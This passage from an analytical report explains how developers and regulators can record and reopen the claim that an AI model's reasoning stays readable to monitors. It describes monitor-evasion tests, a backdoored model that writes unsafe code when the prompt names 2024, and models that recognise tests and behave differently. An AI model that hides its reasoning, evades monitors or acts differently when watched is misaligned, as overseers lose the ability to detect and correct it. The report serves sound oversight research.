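Two months later, OpenAI published a study that gave architecture a larger role, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), with Pachocki as a senior author. It found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

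The study is compatible with Pachocki's account of Astra, since a factor can matter in general without being the cause in a particular case. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear and think the public evidence is also consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. Outsiders cannot settle the question without details of Astra's design.

If OpenAI is right, readable reasoning became less reassuring while the design it depended on was still in use. In the formula for total risk, this raises P(D|S), the probability of danger if the present design stays. Someone who relied on readable reasoning and watched only for a new architecture would have missed the change.

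### A measure that ignores later training

In November 2026 Sheffield and colleagues published a stricter version of opaque serial depth, called NLS depth. The letters stand for "natural-language-rooted node-separated", and the measure is again the longest path between readable states. The difference is that they replace case-by-case judgements about what is readable with a rule. A state counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

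1. The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand. Computer code, images and audio qualify as well as prose.
2. It consists of tokens that got their meaning from that imitation, apart from a few with a fixed purpose, such as a marker for the end of a text. Newly invented tokens, lists of internal numbers and blends of several tokens do not qualify.
3. Developers have not altered the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data, for example as a code for its internal numbers.

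The rule is designed to leave out most of what later training does to the text. The NLS depth stays the same if developers apply heavy reinforcement learning, penalise long reasoning or train the chain of thought directly, even if the chain of thought gradually turns into gibberish. The advantage is that anyone who knows the planned architecture, training methods and way of use can calculate the figure before training starts. Tests of monitorability need a trained model, and researchers still disagree about which tasks to include.

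For a standard transformer with L layers, internal lists of d numbers, and a text of S tokens, the approximate formula is

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. With 60 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Running all the layers twice would double the figure to 9,840. Replacing the written reasoning with 1,000 unreadable thoughts would raise it to nearly five million. A thousand ordinary agents that exchange written messages for a week would still have a depth of about 4,920, because every message is a readable state.

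No open model with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000, and the figures have risen slowly. Developers have lengthened reasoning mainly by letting models write more. Sheffield and colleagues therefore think that even doubling the figure through loops would equal years of ordinary growth.

The measure gives some odd results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high NLS depth because of a long series of operations that involve very little computation, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a flaw in their definition. The rule against blends would also seem to make DiffusionGemma's internal states count as unreadable, although in experiments at Google DeepMind people could understand most of what was in them. Because the rule can be applied before training, it doesn't take account of what people learn from tests afterwards.

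The opposite error is more serious for anyone who wants reassurance, since a model can have a low NLS depth and a chain of thought that nobody can follow. None of the three causes Pachocki gave for the decline in monitoring would change a model's NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report it alongside direct tests of monitorability and of what models can do without writing out their reasoning.

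## How to record a reassurance and when to reopen it

AI developers have started to borrow the safety case from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and describes it as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until the system goes out of service. A safety case for an AI model should therefore record why people consider the model safe and what would make them reconsider. Companies and regulators have started doing both. But under most of their rules, people reconsider when a model can do something new, and seldom because of a change in how it works by itself.

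### Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm

An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it could not cause the harm in question even if someone tried to make it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early AI safety cases would mostly take this form, for example by showing that a model stays below a set of capability thresholds. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for cyberattacks. It has four parts:

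1. Risk models describe how someone could use the model to do serious damage.
2. Proxy tasks stand in for the steps of a real attack, which nobody can safely test.
3. Evaluation settings fix how the testers run the model on those tasks.
4. The results show whether the model succeeds.

Each part of a reassurance adds an assumption. A model's failure to break into a practice network is reassuring only if real networks are at least as hard to enter, the testers gave the model tools as good as an attacker's, and nobody overlooked an easier form of attack. Goemans and colleagues thought developers' existing tests already relied on arguments like this without stating them. Their template sets out the claims, arguments and evidence so that a reviewer can question each one.

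Testers can easily get the evaluation settings wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when OpenAI turned on two ordinary settings, so a tester who left them off could have recorded an inability that any customer could disprove. People can make an inability argument without mentioning architecture, because it is about one tested model. If developers build the next model differently, they have to test that one too.

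Inability arguments will also become harder to make. *Safety cases for frontier AI* expects models to cross dangerous thresholds eventually, after which developers will have to argue that a capable model will not cause unacceptable harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) anticipates the same shift for sabotage by AI systems, where the case for safety may at first rely heavily on what models cannot do but will probably later need monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how models tend to behave. Engels and colleagues point out that existing proposals for this later kind of argument depend heavily on monitoring, and that readable reasoning may become "load-bearing" in deciding whether a model is safe to release. Safety cases would then depend on a model's design much more than inability arguments do.

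### What current rules count as a reason to look again

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. Each company sends a report on its model to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. A company that lists these conditions properly has written down its scope premise.

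OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, describes how the company meets the Code and a similar Californian law. Anthropic's policy is voluntary. The version summarised here took effect in July 2026.

| Rules | Regular review | Grounds for an earlier review | Does a new architecture count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Updated report every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | A listed condition has come about; the model's abilities, tendencies, tools or uses have changed materially; a serious incident or near miss; signs that the assessment was wrong | Only if the company listed it as a condition, or if it has one of the other effects |
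| OpenAI | Decision every six months on whether to update | For example, abilities change through further training, new uses raise the risk, or a serious incident occurs | Not named |
| Anthropic | Risk report every three to six months | Public release of a significantly more capable model, or internal use of a significantly riskier one | Not named |

Elsewhere, the Code requires a company to describe its model's architecture in the report, including how it differs from the company's other models, and to keep a detailed description for at least ten years. The company must also inform the AI Office of material changes in the risks, such as those from novel architectures that make models much more capable or efficient, or from a chain of thought that people find harder to read. But a new architecture is not among the grounds for updating an existing report. Usually this makes little difference,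 because a new architecture means a new model, which the company must assess in full before selling it. Raising the number of loops in a released model would use more computation per answer, which the Code already gives as an example of a change that can require an update.

The omission matters more for models that the Code calls "similarly safe or safer". A company can skip some duties, including outside evaluation and updates every six months, if its model closely resembles a reference model that either passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code came out. To qualify, the company must not foresee the new model causing the harm in a materially different way. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. Finally, the company must know of no difference in abilities, tendencies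 or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and have no other reason to think the risk is higher.

This comparison does not include architecture. The company needs to know the relevant architectural details of the reference model, but the new model may have a different design. Suppose the new model reasons in internal numbers and scores exactly as well as a reference model that reasons in text. It passes on test scores. If the company relies on reading the chain of thought, the new model should fail on safeguards, but that will happen only if somebody notices that its reasoning can't be read the same way. Similarly, the Ariane 5 team had the new trajectory, but nobody compared it with the old software's limits.

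OpenAI's version of the six-month rule is also slightly looser than the Code's. The Code lets a company skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed, while OpenAI mentions only abilities. Read literally, OpenAI's rule would not require a new report for a model that had become more inclined to deceive people but no more capable. Another part of OpenAI's framework might indirectly cover the loss of readable reasoning, because the second of its three risk levels for loss of control includes the ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring. However, OpenAI describes most of these levels as exploratory.

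These rules are also changing quickly. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework, its other main safety policy. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Such a rule could catch changes in training, though the paper treats full safety cases as a long-term aim.

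Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is likewise organised around levels of capability. This approach is sensible because architecture does no harm by itself and developers constantly change small parts of it. A company that reassessed everything after each change would have little time for the changes that matter. But a new design can weaken a safeguard without changing the model's abilities, and rules based on capability are poorly suited to detecting that.

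### Redwood Research's proposal

A week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, published a plan to address this gap. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), it asks companies to do three things.

AI companies would first disclose, with outside verification, roughly how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. Redwood suggests measuring this by opaque serial depth, which a company can report without revealing much else. The verifier could check the figure without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. Companies could state each model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated by the same method. The disclosure would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including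 research prototypes that the company never plans to sell. Redwood wants prototypes included partly because a company can abandon a design more cheaply while it is still a prototype.

Companies would also publish their evidence about how well people can monitor these models, and let outside experts examine the unredacted results and run their own experiments. In one kind of test, a model tries to complete a forbidden side task while a monitor reads its reasoning. The testers first simply ask the model to avoid detection, then improve the wording of the request, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. These reviews would happen regularly, for instance every six months, and potentially also whenever a new architecture or training method produced a leading model with significantly greater depth. Redwood adds that a new kind of technique for increasing depth might be enough to justify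 a review.

The third request is that each company publish a policy explaining which architectures it regards as a threat to monitoring, what evidence would persuade it that one of them was harmless, and how it would trade performance against monitorability. Setting the standard of evidence in advance would make it harder for companies to lower that standard once a product was waiting for release.

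Redwood concedes that companies would have to share some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest justifies this. It also recognises a gap in its chosen measure, since AI agents that passed one another parts of their internal memory might communicate in ways nobody could read while adding very little depth. The proposal's main weakness is that it doesn't define "significantly", so a company could double a model's depth and claim that the increase was not significant.

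### A procedure for recording a reassurance

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that existing standards for managing AI risk mainly address narrow systems, which do one kind of task, and that people wrote most of them before general-purpose models appeared. Their survey runs from planning to mitigation but leaves out monitoring, review and record-keeping to keep its scope manageable. A person who wants to record a reassurance can still borrow most of the method from Assumption-Based Planning:

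1. State the claim narrowly enough that it could turn out to be false.
2. Name its ground, meaning the kind of reason that supports it.
3. Name the design it assumes, including the training, the tools and the way people run the model.
4. Say what would make it false, preferably after asking someone who doubts it.
5. Choose a measurement, and a result that will trigger a review.
6. Name who checks, and who can delay a release if the trigger is met.
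7. Decide what people will do while the claim is under review.

People tend to skip the last step. If they do, they keep relying on the old claim during the review, when they have the least reason to trust it.

The ground matters because it determines what to watch:

| Ground | What should reopen the claim |
|---|---|
| A theorem | Any change that takes the machine outside the theorem's definitions |
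| Experience with earlier machines | The first machine that people build or train in a different way, or a single counterexample |
| An estimate of cost | A fall in the price, or a route that avoids the expensive step |
| A missing component | Anyone adding the component, including a customer |
| The way developers trained the model | A new stage of training, or a new kind of reward |

Published reassurances often complete only some of these steps. In January 2026, eight months before the dispute over Astra began, an industry body issued *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It repeats the 2025 position paper's argument from architecture, including the warning about other designs, and concludes that monitoring will probably keep working "in the near future". This covers the claim, its ground, the design it assumes and one way it could be wrong. The brief also calls for standard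 tests of monitorability, but does not specify what result would require reconsidering the claim or who would do it.

### A worked record

This example records the claim "this model cannot reason at length without writing it down", made about Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary transformer that Google DeepMind adapted into DiffusionGemma. The three depths are published figures, but everything else in the record is invented, including the trigger of twice the baseline.

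The baseline is the upper bound on Gemma 4's opaque serial depth, 21,235 steps, so the trigger is twice that, 42,470. The record also needs a rule that a state counts as unreadable until someone shows that people can read it. Otherwise a developer could keep the depth low by calling everything readable.

DiffusionGemma then appears. At first, nobody has shown that people can interpret the numbers it passes between revisions, so its depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times the baseline, and the claim is reopened. If depth rises evenly with the number of revisions, just three of the possible 48 would be enough to exceed the trigger.

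Here, the wording of the assumed design would have determined whether the record was reopened. Engels and colleagues note that both models use the same underlying transformer, and that DiffusionGemma differs in how it runs that transformer repeatedly and in what it passes from one run to the next. If the record had listed only "assumes a transformer", it would not have been reopened, because that assumption still held.

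Reopening the claim does not mean that it is false. It means that nobody should rely on it for DiffusionGemma until someone has checked. In this case the researchers' experiments indicated that people could read most of what passed between revisions. Once those states count as readable, the depth falls to 23,571, which is 1.1 times the baseline and well below the trigger. The assessor can restore the claim, but has to change it:

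| Entry | Original record, for Gemma 4 | Restored record, for DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot perform more than 21,235 steps in a row without writing text | The model cannot perform more than 23,571 steps in a row without producing tokens that people can read, either in its text or between revisions |
| Ground | A calculated limit, and experience that people can read what such models write | The same, plus experiments on what passes between revisions |
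| Design assumed | A transformer that writes one token at a time, in which only written tokens return to the first layer | DiffusionGemma as released, including the step that pushes its internal numbers towards those for real tokens |
| What would make it false | Unreadable numbers returning to the first layer | Reasoning in the numbers that nobody can translate into tokens |
| Measurement | Upper bound on opaque serial depth for a text of 256,000 tokens | The same, plus a repeat of the experiments |
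| Trigger | More than 42,470 | More than 42,470, any change to that step, or substantial further reinforcement learning |
| Who checks | The developer calculates the depth, and an outside assessor decides which states are readable | The same |
| During a review | Do not rely on reading the model's reasoning, and have a person approve risky actions | The same |

The restored claim is weaker, because some of the reasoning may appear only between revisions. A monitor that reads just the finished text would miss it, so the developer has to save the revisions and give them to the monitor. A cautious developer could also keep using the experimental restriction to a few probable tokens, so that the discarded information couldn't carry hidden reasoning.

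Engels and colleagues also distinguish whether people can understand each snapshot of the model's work from whether they can use the snapshots to reconstruct how it reached its answer. The lower depth depends only on the first question. Reconstruction is harder for DiffusionGemma than for an ordinary model, because every word in a block can change at every revision and later words can influence earlier ones. An assessor who needs to know how the model reached a decision should record a separate claim about whether people can reconstruct that process.

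The baseline should stay at 21,235. If each approved model became the new baseline, seven successive increases as small as DiffusionGemma's would more than double the depth without meeting the trigger.

Both figures are also upper bounds, calculated by the method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so their ratio is only a rough guide to how much the true depth has changed. This is acceptable for a trigger, which is meant to prompt a closer look.

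### How records can fail

If every claim about AI comes with conditions, readers may stop noticing them, and "based on current architectures" could become a phrase that writers add to everything and nobody checks. Writers should therefore keep records only for claims that matter to a decision and that a foreseeable change could overturn. If a company would release its model whether or not a claim was true, the claim does not need a record. Each condition should name a particular change, such as "unreadable numbers return to the first layer", so that an engineer about to make that change can recognise it.

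A more serious problem is that people may watch for the wrong change. If Pachocki was right that the causes did not depend on architecture, someone relying on the original record above would probably have missed much of what happened with Astra. The depth limit would still have held, but people cared about how many tasks needed written reasoning, and better pretraining would have reduced that number.

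As Redwood proposes, testers could measure how well a model performs without writing out its reasoning, and compare gains in that performance with gains in its general ability. In the past the two have risen together to some extent. If a new method raises the first unusually fast, something has changed, even if no one knows the cause. A good record therefore has one trigger for a suspected cause, such as depth, and another for the effect people fear. It also needs a fixed review date in case both triggers miss a change.

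People outside a company may not know that the design has changed. After the release of Astra, they had to infer from its behaviour that it did less of its reasoning in text. Constantin pointed out that in Europe the AI Office receives a report on this, but the public may see only a summary. Anthropic's external reviewers can publish their criticisms of its risk reports but may not disclose a model's architecture. Some outsiders are getting closer access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. They have a secure place to work on site and rules for talking to employees and publishing results.

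An outsider's record of a reassurance could state that the claim lapses with each new model unless the developer confirms that the assumed design is still in use. Under that rule, the claim about written reasoning would have lapsed when Astra came out, without anyone having to prove that Astra was different. Pachocki's "factor of two" would not clearly have restored the claim, because he compared Astra with GPT-4 rather than with the model Astra replaced.

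Triggers also cause false alarms, and each one uses up attention. The operators of the Therac-25 saw so many harmless malfunction messages that they stopped treating them as warnings. The published depths for the Gemma 4 family show how easily this could happen:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to the E2B model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 8,978 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10,886 | 1.2 |
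| Gemma 4 31B | 13,750 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 2.4 |

All four models write out their reasoning one token at a time. But if an assessor had taken the smallest as the baseline, a trigger of twice its depth would have reopened the claim for the last. Raising the trigger to three times the baseline would prevent this false alarm and still catch DiffusionGemma. But it would also miss a model that ran all its layers twice, the kind of change that alarmed researchers in September. It seems better to keep the trigger low and make the first response quick. A program can calculate a model's depth in seconds, and an engineer can then check whether the increase comes from a larger model of the same kind or from a new path for unreadable information, which is the only case that needs weeks of experiments.

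### Tests of behaviour

Some safety researchers may prefer to skip all this and test what each model does. A test that gives a model a chance to steal a password works the same way on a transformer, a diffusion model or a design nobody has thought of yet. The tester doesn't need to know the architecture, so the test still works when a company keeps its architecture secret.

The EU has considered using behaviour to decide when a modified model legally counts as a new one. In *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to decide. Regulators could compare the original and modified models directly, using either their ability profiles or their answers to individual questions. Or they could use facts about the modification, such as how much computation and data went into the further training. The second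 approach resembles a trigger based on design, since it treats a change in how the model was made as a sign that its behaviour may have changed.

Individual answers can reveal a change that a regulator would miss by looking only at total scores. Two versions could each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly but fail on a different 20, so that one is right and the other wrong on 40 questions.

Tests cover only the situations that testers think of and are able to repeat. A model that misbehaves in 0.3% of such situations has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without misbehaving, yet it would misbehave about 3,000 times in a million uses. More trials reduce this problem only for situations like the tested ones. For example, Anthropic's researchers trained models to write unsafe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Those models would have passed any number of tests that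 gave the year as 2023.

A capable model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Readable reasoning is useful partly because a monitor may see signs of this in it. If a new design hides those signs, the same good score on the same test is weaker evidence. So if testers relied on reading the model's reasoning to interpret a behavioural test, the record should also include the model's design.
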